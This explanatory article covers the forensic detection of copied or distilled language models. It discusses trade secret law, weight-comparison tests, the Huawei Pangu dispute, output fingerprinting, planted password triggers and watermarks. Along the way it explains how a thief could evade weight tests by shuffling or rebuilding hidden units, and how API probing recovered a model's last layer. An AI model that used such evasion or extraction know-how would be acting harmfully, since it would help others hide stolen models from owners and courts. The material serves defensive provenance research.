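Two companies can lawfully own the same training method. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US federal law for trade secret claims, prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to learn how it was made) and independent derivation from that term. A rival that finds the same method through its own experiments has therefore not acquired it improperly, even if the first company kept it secret.

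The claimant has to identify a specific secret, not just lost know-how in general, and show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret and that the information is valuable because others don't know it. Only 105 of the roughly 14,000 pages that Ding took contained trade secrets, according to Reuters coverage that Infobae relays. The claimant must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret, and knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained it improperly. Ding had taken the files himself, but a claim against a rival company needs a further link between the company and the employee who took the secret, which xAI's complaint lacked.

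Direct evidence that a rival used a secret is rare, so courts sometimes let a jury infer use from access to the secret and similarity between the products. For AI models this inference is weak unless the similarity lies in the secret itself. In the worked example with invented numbers, hired staff or a leaked recipe accounted for 20% of all cases but only 16% of those with both a sudden gain and a resemblance, because distillation was more likely to produce both. A civil claimant has to show that its account is more likely than not. The 16% falls well short of that, and it includes lawful hiring.

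An arbitrary detail shared by both companies' training code would be much better evidence. It could be the same programming error, or a setting that matches to five digits for no technical reason. Such details, like the fictitious entries in the telephone directory, are unlikely to match by chance. But the rival's code is private, and a claimant usually cannot demand to see it until a judge accepts that the complaint is plausible. xAI's case never reached that stage. A rival that developed the method itself can answer with dated records of the experiments that led to it, including failed ones.

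The law is less settled on whether a company may learn a recipe from a model's answers. Studying a product that anybody can buy looks like reverse engineering, which the Act allows. But a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names may be using misrepresentation, which the Act lists among improper means. A court would also have to decide whether the answers reveal a secret, since the provider sells them to customers.

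## What does comparing the weights themselves show?

To find out whether a rival copied a model and not just its training method, a court would ideally compare the two weight files. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, and those numbers leave traces in the finished weights.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why training doesn't erase these traces. A model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which you can think of as a position in space. If someone rotated that whole space and adjusted all the layers to fit, the model would give exactly the same answers. Training pushes the weights only in directions that change the answers, so the arbitrary orientation from initialisation survives. This isn't exactly true of AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, but Zhang and Goldstein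 could still trace models after trillions of tokens of further training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that different starting numbers give models distinct fingerprints, which training preserves.

A derived model's weights usually stay close to those of its source. A simple way to measure this is cosine similarity, which treats the two files as long lists of numbers, a and b:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

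The result is close to zero if the lists are unrelated, because positive and negative products cancel out, and close to one if one list is a lightly changed copy of the other. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a score of 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Few cases are this clear, though, and a similarity score alone doesn't show how often chance would produce it.

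### A test that shuffles hidden units

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed a test whose null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, is that two models' weights are statistically independent. This is true whenever the models started from independent random initialisations, even if they share an architecture, a recipe and all their training data. Zhu and colleagues also count a student model as independent of its teacher if it learned only from the teacher's outputs. The test is therefore useful for investigating theft, because it should detect a copied weight file without being triggered by distillation through an API, a leaked recipe or convergence.

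The test relies on the hidden units inside a model's layers. Each unit multiplies the layer's inputs by its incoming weights, applies a fixed function to the result and multiplies that by its outgoing weights. The layer then adds up what its units produce. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so anyone can swap two hidden units, along with their weights, without changing any of the model's answers.

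The order of the hidden units is arbitrary during training too. Initialisation draws every unit's weights in the same way, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so training is just as likely to produce a shuffled version of a model as the original. If a rival fine-tuned a copy of the company's model, its first hidden unit should still match the company's first, whereas in a separately trained model that unit should resemble the company's first no more than the company's third.

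Here is a toy example with four hidden units, each of which has a single incoming weight.

| Hidden unit | Company's model | Fine-tuned copy | Separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The test needs a statistic that measures how well two models match, and here it is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. For the fine-tuned copy the sum is 0.03. We can arrange the company's four units in 24 orders, and none of the other 23 brings the sum below 0.73. For the separately trained model the sum is 4.05, and 12 of the other 23 orders match better. The p-value is the original order's rank among all the versions:

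p = (1 + number of shuffled versions that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled versions)

The p-value is 1 ÷ 24, or about 0.04, for the copy and 13 ÷ 24, or about 0.54, for the separately trained model. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.04 or less occurs about 4% of the time.

Even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 1 ÷ 24 in this example. With three hidden units there are only six orders, so the limit is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Real layers have far more units (14,336 in Llama 3.1-8B), so computing time sets the limit instead. With 99 random shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching one in a million takes 999,999 shuffles.

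Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit with a different statistic. They pair each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. In a derived model, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In a separately trained model, the pairing is random. They then calculate the rank correlation between the units' positions in the two models:

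r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here d is the difference between the positions of two paired units and h is the number of hidden units. A perfect match gives r = 1. For random pairings, r has a known distribution, so a formula converts it into a p-value without any shuffling. With 14,336 units, random pairings rarely give an r more than 0.02 from zero.

Zhu and colleagues compute a p-value for each layer and combine them with a standard method. If 32 layers each had a p-value of 0.01, the combined p-value would be below 10⁻³⁰.

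### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation shows that 69 pairs are related and 141 are not. The tests based on pairing units gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. For several fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's usual number format. Four unrelated models they compared with Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

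One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2, but the test still easily detected the relationship. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. By that measure, Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two separately trained models were.

The test also helped trace the origin of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked online in early 2024. Its p-value against Llama 2-70B was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so Miqu derives from Llama 2. The p-value against Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, was 0.57. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so this ancestry is not evidence that Mistral stole anything, and it doesn't explain how Miqu leaked.

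An investigator also needs to know whether the test would wrongly flag a model from a company that had only followed the same recipe. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initialisation and the order of the data. This is about as close to the original as a company could get by following a leaked recipe. They applied four versions of the test at four points in training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05 (it was 0.027), about as many as chance would produce. The two models trained on only 18 billion tokens, far fewer than a leading model, but the proof behind the basic test doesn't depend on the amount of training.

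The proof also makes assumptions about only one of the two models, so a company that knows how it trained its own model can trust a small p-value without relying on the rival's account of the other. The main assumption is that training treated all hidden units alike. Giving units different learning rates depending on their position, for example, would violate it.

A small p-value shows that two models are related but not how. The rival's model may descend from the company's, the company's from the rival's, or both from a third. The investigator must rule out a shared open-weight base model and then use other evidence to work out who copied whom. The test would also flag the rare case from the previous section where a rival runs leaked training code with the same random seed, because the two initialisations would be identical.

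### Disguised copies and different architectures

A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the stolen model's hidden units. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but its units no longer line up with the original's. *FNF* (2026) points out that shuffling and rescaling the weights is enough to evade simple methods that compare them directly.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, known as "gate" and "up". A thief who shuffles one set generally has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once using the gate weights' outputs and once using the up weights' outputs. If the thief moved unit 1 to position 3, both pairings will match unit 1 with position 3. If the models are unrelated, the two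 pairings will agree only by chance.

This test also separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues then tried to fool it using Vicuna, a model based on Llama 2. They replaced the hidden units in one of its 32 layers with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to do the same job. They repeated this for every layer, and the test still detected the connection each time. The test's results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs, but Zhu and colleagues can't prove that they are exact p-values. They also can't list every possible disguise, so a thief who knows the test might find one that works.

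Because the second test doesn't require the two models to have the same number of layers or hidden units, it can find copied parts inside a model of a different size. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks Meta had probably used for the smaller model's 28. Developers can also add layers to a copied model. SOLAR-10.7B is based on Mistral-7B's weights but has 48 layers instead of 32, according to *FNF*.

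Some models don't have gate and up weights. For these, Zhu and colleagues train a small substitute with both to imitate the relevant part of each model, then compare the substitutes. This gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and values between 0.36 and 0.77 for unrelated models.

DistilGPT2 also came out as closely related to GPT-2. Its developers had started from some of GPT-2's own layers, which an API customer can't do, so the match isn't a false positive even though distillation is supposed to count as independent. An investigator should therefore ask what the student's weights were before distillation. The same question applies to *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that fingerprints stayed similar after "distillation-related modifications". A fingerprint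 can survive distillation if the student already had the teacher's weights, but there is no reason to expect a student to acquire it from the teacher's answers alone.

### How other methods compare

Researchers have proposed many other weight-level tests. HuRef, from 2024, uses cosine similarity and also compares products of weight matrices that simple disguises such as shuffling don't change. REEF gives both models the same inputs and compares their internal representations. Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, starts with the two models' embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each token, and finds the rotation that best aligns them. This rotation should be close to zero or a reordering of the columns if the models are related, and random if they are not.

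MDIR turns the quality of the alignment into a p-value:

p ≈ d! × e^(−T² ÷ 2)

Here d is the number of columns in the table and T measures how closely the rotation matches the best reordering. T is usually near zero for a fixed reordering of unrelated tables and equals d for a perfect match. The factor d! corrects for searching through every possible reordering. For a perfect match between tables with 4,096 columns, the p-value has more than three million zeros after the decimal point, so a mislabelled file is a more likely cause of a false match than coincidence.

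Zhang and Goldstein report results for five methods on LeaFBench, a public set of related and unrelated models.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related models found at a 1% false positive rate | Gives p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How gradients respond to changed inputs | 81.2% | 37.4% | No |
| REEF | Internal representations | 89.2% | 63.4% | No |
| HuRef | Weight directions and products | 99.2% | 94.3% | No |
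| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.6% | 99.2% | No |
| MDIR | Alignment of the embedding tables | 100% | 100% | Yes |

These figures come from the developers of the winning method, so independent tests would be welcome. A 1% false positive rate is quite high for an accusation of theft. In the earlier example, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate raised the probability of theft from about 5% to 98%. A test with HuRef's detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise it to only about 84%.

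Other comparisons tested how well the methods work on altered models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that REEF's scores varied considerably among models pruned from Llama 2-7B, some of which had also been trained further. Both that paper and *SELF* (2025) found that HuRef's scores drop on some fine-tuned models. SELF detected related models that HuRef missed, and it also recognised pruned models. Zhu and colleagues found ways to disguise a model that defeat HuRef but not their second test.

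*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention shifts between pairs of prompts that differ only slightly. It reports similarities above 0.98 for derived models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. A thief who knows the method could try to close this wide gap, and a gap between typical scores doesn't give the probability of a rare false alarm.

Tools for everyday use combine several signals. Cisco tested its provenance kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 similar and 56 dissimilar, and the kit misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four and halving its width, or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed model and correctly classified OpenLLaMA as unrelated to Llama 2.

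Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to avoid false accusations, even if that means missing some related models. It reports a match only if it estimates a probability of at least 90% that the models are related, and gives an inconclusive result between 50% and 90%. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 derived models and had no false positives among 107 difficult pairs of unrelated models. That is a good record, but a tool that wrongly matches nearly 3% of such pairs in the long run would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons. The pairs also share models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would.

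### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The best-known public accusation based on weights used the PDF method in the table above. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at four weight matrices in each layer, called Q, K, V and O, which control how the model relates tokens to one another. They calculated the standard deviation (the spread) of the weights in each matrix and plotted it from the first layer to the last. This gave four curves per model, which they rescaled and compared with those of other models.

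Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's (0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O). Most correlations among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared were between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. They also checked models with known origins. Alibaba had turned a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and its curves stayed similar to the original's. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of turning Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu in the same way and of falsely claiming to have trained Pangu from scratch.

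Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Pangu's code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and followed the licences by keeping the notices (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). This is a reasonable explanation for the notice, since a company can reuse another's code without using its weights, but it doesn't explain the correlations.

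The statistic is a weak basis for the charge. A standard deviation doesn't depend on where each number sits in the matrix, so scrambling all the weights would destroy the model but leave the standard deviation unchanged. Two matrices with no matching weights can also have equal standard deviations because the companies used similar initialisation and training settings. The permutation test avoids this by checking whether particular units match.

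Correlations between smooth curves can also be high by chance. Suppose one model's standard deviations over four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.027, and an unrelated model's are 0.031, 0.032, 0.036 and 0.037. Their correlation is 0.98 because both rise with depth. Unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on this statistic, whereas Bin Adil and Aamir's direct comparison of weights gave 0.003 for an unrelated pair. A high score is therefore weaker evidence here than in a direct comparison.

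Pangu's scores are still unusual among the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, and Huawei should explain them better than it has. Somebody removed the analysis from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained available. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July 2025. Bin Adil and Aamir, writing a year later, say the dispute played out in the press, with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

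A better test should be possible, because Huawei and Alibaba have each published their model's weights. An independent team could compare individual weights in the attention layers and look for matching units, allowing for the different architectures. If the two models were related, Huawei would have misdescribed Pangu's origins and might have broken Qwen's licence terms. Reusing Qwen2.5-14B's weights still wouldn't be weight theft in the sense used here, because anybody can download them.

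### Comparing weights that companies keep private

All these tests need both models' weights, or at least measurements taken from them, so who can run them depends on which files are public. Most leading American companies don't publish their weights.

| Company's weights | Rival's weights | Who can compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Anyone |
| Private | Public | The company |
| Public | Private | The rival |
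| Private | Private | Nobody, without an agreement or a court order |

Claude and Kimi K3 are in the second row. Anthropic can compare their weights privately, but if it announced a match, outsiders could not verify it. If the rival also keeps its weights private, the company can study only the rival model's answers.

A court or a trusted third party could solve this problem by examining both files. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement for image-generating models. The examiner, such as a judge, gets the owner's model, the suspect model and some public models for comparison. The owner also provides training images it has never disclosed. Image models tend to reconstruct images they trained on more accurately than new ones, so the examiner checks whether the suspect model reconstructs the secret images unusually well and whether the public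 models do worse. Both results must have a p-value below one in a million.

This test measures what a model has memorized, so a rival that had stolen the training images and trained its own model on them might fail it too. For language models, the permutation test is better suited to detecting copied weights. It also needs no secret training data, although the examiner could use such data as a second check.

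The examiner could run an agreed test on a computer with no outside connection and release only the p-values, so neither company would see the other's weights. The companies might not have to hand over complete files. Each could instead calculate and send a fingerprint like those modelDNA uses, which take up about 1.5 megabytes and contain samples from fixed positions in the weights. However, a company with something to hide could send a false fingerprint, so in a serious dispute the examiner should calculate both from the complete files.

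A rival could also hand over the wrong model. To check, the examiner could send the same prompts to the file and to the rival's public service, and compare the answers and, where available, the token probabilities. If the rival no longer runs the model, the examiner would instead need archived files and records showing which version ran when. The company's model needs checking too, because a company could frame a rival whose weights are public by fine-tuning a copy of the rival's model and presenting it as its own earlier work. Dated backups would make that much harder.

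A sudden gain or a similar style would probably not make a claim plausible enough for a court to order an examination of the weights. A finding of no match would cover only the files that the examiner received. A rival could have used a stolen model privately to train a separate model on its answers, and the permutation test would correctly show that the two sets of weights are independent.

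## What can be learned from the suspect model's answers alone?

If a rival keeps its weights private and no court has ordered it to hand them over, a company can still send prompts to the rival's model and study the answers. Some tests need only the text of the answers, while others also need token probabilities, which many providers restrict.

Similarity between two models' answers is not enough to show how they are related. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned derivative. A useful test has to look for something a model would get only from copied weights, or only from training on the company's answers.

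### The geometry of token probabilities

A model's last layer turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. These scores are known as logits:

logits = W × h

Here W is a table of weights with V rows and d columns. The model then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_v = e^(logit_v) ÷ Σ_u e^(logit_u)

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so most combinations of probabilities cannot occur. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and two numbers in h, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Whatever h is, the first two logits have the same sum as the last two, so p₁ × p₂ = p₃ × p₄ for every prompt. A separately trained model has a different W and would not satisfy this equation. Llama 3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in h, so its probabilities satisfy more than 120,000 such equations.

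In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this structure to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. They recovered it only up to an unknown transformation, but that is enough to identify the rules. The same year, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues showed that the rules can serve as a model's signature, and in 2025 they added a stricter signature. Many models rescale h to a fixed length before the last layer, which confines the logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. It is very hard to forge probabilities that lie on this surface without having the weights.

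A company knows its own W, so it can check whether a suspect model's probabilities follow the same rules. A stolen copy would follow all of them if the thief had changed nothing or only shuffled its hidden units. If fine-tuning had shifted W slightly, the company would look for a near match. Student models, models built from a leaked recipe and independently developed models normally have their own last layers, so they should not match. As with comparisons of the weights, the main risk of a false accusation arises when both models were built on the same open-weight base model.

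Getting enough probabilities is difficult in practice. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is useless here, because 4,096 adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any 20 values. Carlini and colleagues got around such limits by using an API setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens, and OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response.

### Memory of the order of training

Models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones, and Kuditipudi and colleagues' test relies on this. If a rival's model is derived from the company's, it should predict the examples that the company used late in training slightly better than those it used early.

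The company needs a record of its training examples in order, and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to them. It calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between each example's position in training and its probability. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so Kuditipudi and colleagues usually divide the suspect's probability by that of an unrelated reference model. The correlation then gives a p-value through a standard formula:

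t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the result depends heavily on the number of examples, n. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 examples give t = 1, which could easily arise by chance. A million examples give t = 10, which would arise by chance less than once in 10²² tries.

The test's false positive rate is exact if the company shuffled its training data at random, as developers usually do. A rival that trained on the same documents would have had no reason to use the same order. Convergence and shared public data should therefore not trigger the test. A leaked recipe should not trigger it either, unless the rival also obtained the ordered data and kept the order.

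Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with up to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that one widely used Pythia model was mislabelled and had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. The signal remained detectable after long further training, but detecting it took more queries. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, one OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴, using 256 million tokens of queries.

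When an API returns only text, the company can estimate the probabilities from the tokens the model produces. Kuditipudi and colleagues still got low p-values from a single rough estimate per example. They also tried to identify a model from text somebody else had generated with unknown prompts. One version of this test needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another needed only a few hundred but required the company to repeat the last part of its own model's training several times on reshuffled data. In small experiments, the, second version stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

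A positive result is strong evidence of descent, but it doesn't rule out distillation. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the company's training run, and a distilled model isn't independent, because it learned from text that the run's final model wrote. If that text carries faint traces of the training order, the distilled model might pick up some of them. They would probably be much weaker than in a copy, but a company should test this on models it has distilled itself before treating a positive result as proof of copied weights.

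### Prompts that single out one model

A company can also search for prompts that its model answers in an arbitrary but stable way. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and pick two tokens at random. An algorithm then adjusts text placed after the instruction until the company's model slightly prefers one token to the other and is unlikely to output anything else. The preference has to be slight because almost any model would share an obvious one. The team repeats this for many pairs and counts how many preferences the suspect model shares.

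If unrelated models chose at random, they would match about 50 preferences out of 100, and the chance of 80 or more would be below one in a billion. Real models' preferences aren't random, because some tokens are common in everybody's training data, so Hu and colleagues set the threshold using models they know to be unrelated. They tested five base models and nearly 700 versions that developers had trained further or compressed, and report high detection rates with almost no false positives. Most of the derived models they missed had also lost much of their general ability. The test works better with token probabilities, but repeatedly sampling the first word also works.

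The prompts are mostly gibberish, so a distiller's transcripts would hardly ever contain them, and a student model is unlikely to learn the teacher's preferences on them. A positive result should therefore point towards copied weights. The false positive rate for students of the same teacher would be worth measuring separately, since a low rate for unrelated models doesn't show that the rate for students is also low.

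One-word answers to ordinary questions are a much simpler fingerprint. Parikh asked models to name a colour, a smell, a villain and so on, and counted the answers. Most models gave the same few answers, but each had some unusual ones that it repeated. For example, one might answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". New answers are then scored against every model's profile:

score = Σ log( (times the model gave this answer + 0.1) ÷ (times it answered the question + 0.1 × number of possible answers) )

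If one model answered "petrichor" five times out of six and another never did, a "petrichor" from the suspect model favours the first by a factor of 5.1 ÷ 0.1 = 51. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% by guessing. It doesn't need token probabilities. Parikh's audit of model-hosting services cost $7.20.

This method is good at identifying which model is answering. It could reveal that a rival's service was passing requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot's did. It is much less useful for showing that one model descends from another, because it always picks the closest model in the collection, even when the suspect is unrelated to all of them. A distilled student might also pick up the answers its teacher gives most often.

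Hidden instructions also complicate the comparison. Adding one line of instructions lowered Parikh's accuracy by six to 16 points. A question asking for the date was billed as 90 to 93 tokens on Kimi K3, accessed through OpenRouter, and as 12 on GPT-4o. The two models split text into tokens differently, but the gap is large for such a short question, which suggests that Moonshot or OpenRouter adds text before the customer's message.

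### Secrets that only a copy should know

In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images, and said it had cost less than $500 to train. Other developers soon noticed that the model closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team tested both models on ancient Chinese characters that it had scanned from bamboo slips held at Tsinghua and labelled itself. It had not released this data, but Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

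This skill was much stronger evidence than a similar style or benchmark score. Public data could not easily explain it, and a team working independently would have had no reason to develop it. The MiniCPM team also found that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to the weights. Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised, and the team withdrew the model. MiniCPM's weights were public, so the Llama3-V team had reused them without acknowledgement rather than stolen them.

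Distillation could, in principle, have passed on the skill. If somebody had shown MiniCPM thousands of pictures of the bamboo slips and trained another model on its answers, the student would have learned both the correct readings and the mistakes. But they would have needed to know about the skill and have suitable pictures. Distillation can pass on a secret only if the teacher's answers reveal it and those answers end up in the student's training data. This is more likely in a popular subject, so an unreleased skill such as a better way of solving a common type of coding problem is weaker evidence of copied weights than an obscure skill.

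A company can also plant a secret in its model, for example by training it to respond to a random password with a particular string of 20 random digits. An unrelated model would produce the right digits by chance about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Distillers would be extremely unlikely to send the original model the password, so a match would point to copied weights. The company should train the model on this example separately and keep it out of the main dataset, because otherwise a rival that stole only the dataset could train a new model that passed the test.

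This resembles the fictitious entries in the telephone directory, but it has drawbacks. The company must modify its model before the theft, and further training might erase the response. Once the password has been demonstrated publicly, a rival can also block it. An outside examiner would need proof that the company chose the password before the rival released its model. The company could provide this by publishing a cryptographic hash in advance, a short code that commits the company to the password without revealing it.

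### Training shadow models for comparison

To test for distillation, an investigator needs to know how models distilled from the teacher normally behave, and how other models behave on the same questions. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) obtain both by training "shadow models". They start with a base model and a set of questions that the suspect's maker is known to have sent to the teacher. They train half of the shadow models on the teacher's reasoning and the other half only on reference answers.

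They then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning, token by token. For each question i, they compare the suspect's result, g_i, with the results of the two groups of shadow models and add up the evidence:

Λ = Σ_i log( P(g_i | distilled) ÷ P(g_i | independent) )

A single question did little better than chance, identifying less than 9% of the distilled models at a 5% false positive rate. The 500 questions together completely separated the distilled models from the independent ones, because the noise in individual questions largely averages out. The p-value comes from the suspect's rank among the independent shadow models, as in the permutation test for weights. With 50 independent shadow models, it can't fall below 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test detected every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent ones. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B and the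 suspects were based on Llama-3.2-3B. The test also worked without token probabilities, when Chen and Du counted only how often a model's most likely token matched the teacher's.

The perfect score is less impressive because the test conditions were so favourable. The suspects shared a base model and a training procedure with the shadow models, and the investigator knew some of their training questions. A provider could get such questions from its API logs, but only if it had linked the right accounts to the suspect's maker. An even bigger problem is that the independent models learned from reference answers, whereas a real rival may have learned from another company's reasoning model or from chatbot text on the web. Such a rival could predict Claude's reasoning better than all 50 independent shadow models without having trained on Claude's answers. A fairer test would add shadow models trained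 on the answers of other teacher models.

Chen and Du's two hypotheses don't include theft, but theft would also give a positive result, because an exact copy of the teacher would predict the teacher's text better than any other model.

If the suspect model's weights are public, an investigator can use them to generate artificial inputs, then compare how the suspect and the teacher's API respond to those inputs. Researchers have had some success with this on image classifiers and image generators, but those results are a poor guide to how well it would work on a large language model.

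The evidence on Kimi K3 is less formal. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* (2026), researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 90 questions. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar ways. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines, did not show the same similarity to Claude. That contrast makes shared web data a less likely explanation, though the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". The results also would not distinguish distillation from theft.

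### Watermarks in the teacher's answers

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude often has several good options for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see a difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

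Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The watermark doesn't identify the customer, so it can't show which account a transcript came from. It is also sparser in code and factual text, where there are fewer acceptable alternatives. This makes it less useful for detecting distillation, since coding is one of the skills distillers want most. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have edited or translated the text.

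A watermark in a rival's answers would be strong evidence that its service was passing requests to Claude. Finding out whether the rival trained on Claude's answers is harder, because the student produces its own text and has only a faint tendency to follow the teacher's word choices. Suppose a key divides the possible tokens into two equal halves at every position, and favours one half. An unrelated model should use favoured tokens about 50% of the time. If a student uses them 51% of the time, the excess over n tokens, measured in standard deviations, is:

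z = (0.51 − 0.50) × 2 × √n

This gives 2 for 10,000 tokens, which could easily be chance, and 6.3 for 100,000, which could not.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive method. They collect about a million tokens of the suspect's text and calculate how the weights of a small model of their own, the probe, would have to change to make that text more likely. They do the same for the teacher's text watermarked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys, then remove the changes that ordinary models' text would also cause. If the suspect learned from watermarked answers, the weight change for its text should be closer in direction to the real key's than to any decoy's. The p-value is the real key's rank among all 1,000 keys divided by 1,000, so it can be as low as 0.001.

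The team trained 1,200 student models from 24 starting models on a teacher's mathematical reasoning. They repeated the experiment with keys that used one, two or three preceding tokens. The table shows the share of students they detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens used | Chang and colleagues' method | Counting favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
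| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The improvement is substantial, but a distiller would still have a reasonable chance of escaping detection, so a negative result doesn't clear a suspect. When no more than 10% of the training examples came from watermarked text, the method did no better than chance in the three-token setting. Further reinforcement learning left the signal intact, but fine-tuning on other reasoning data almost eliminated it from the answers. The signal also depended on the subject of the questions. With the three-token key and a 1% false positive rate, Chang and colleagues detected 83% of one group of students when they asked mathematics questions like those in the students' training, but only 4% when they asked coding questions.

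Another approach is to choose the teacher's words specifically so that a student will learn the watermark. Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, presented such a method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student and adjust each token's score according to this formula:

adjustment for token v = q_v × (1 − g) if v is favoured, or −q_v × g if it is not

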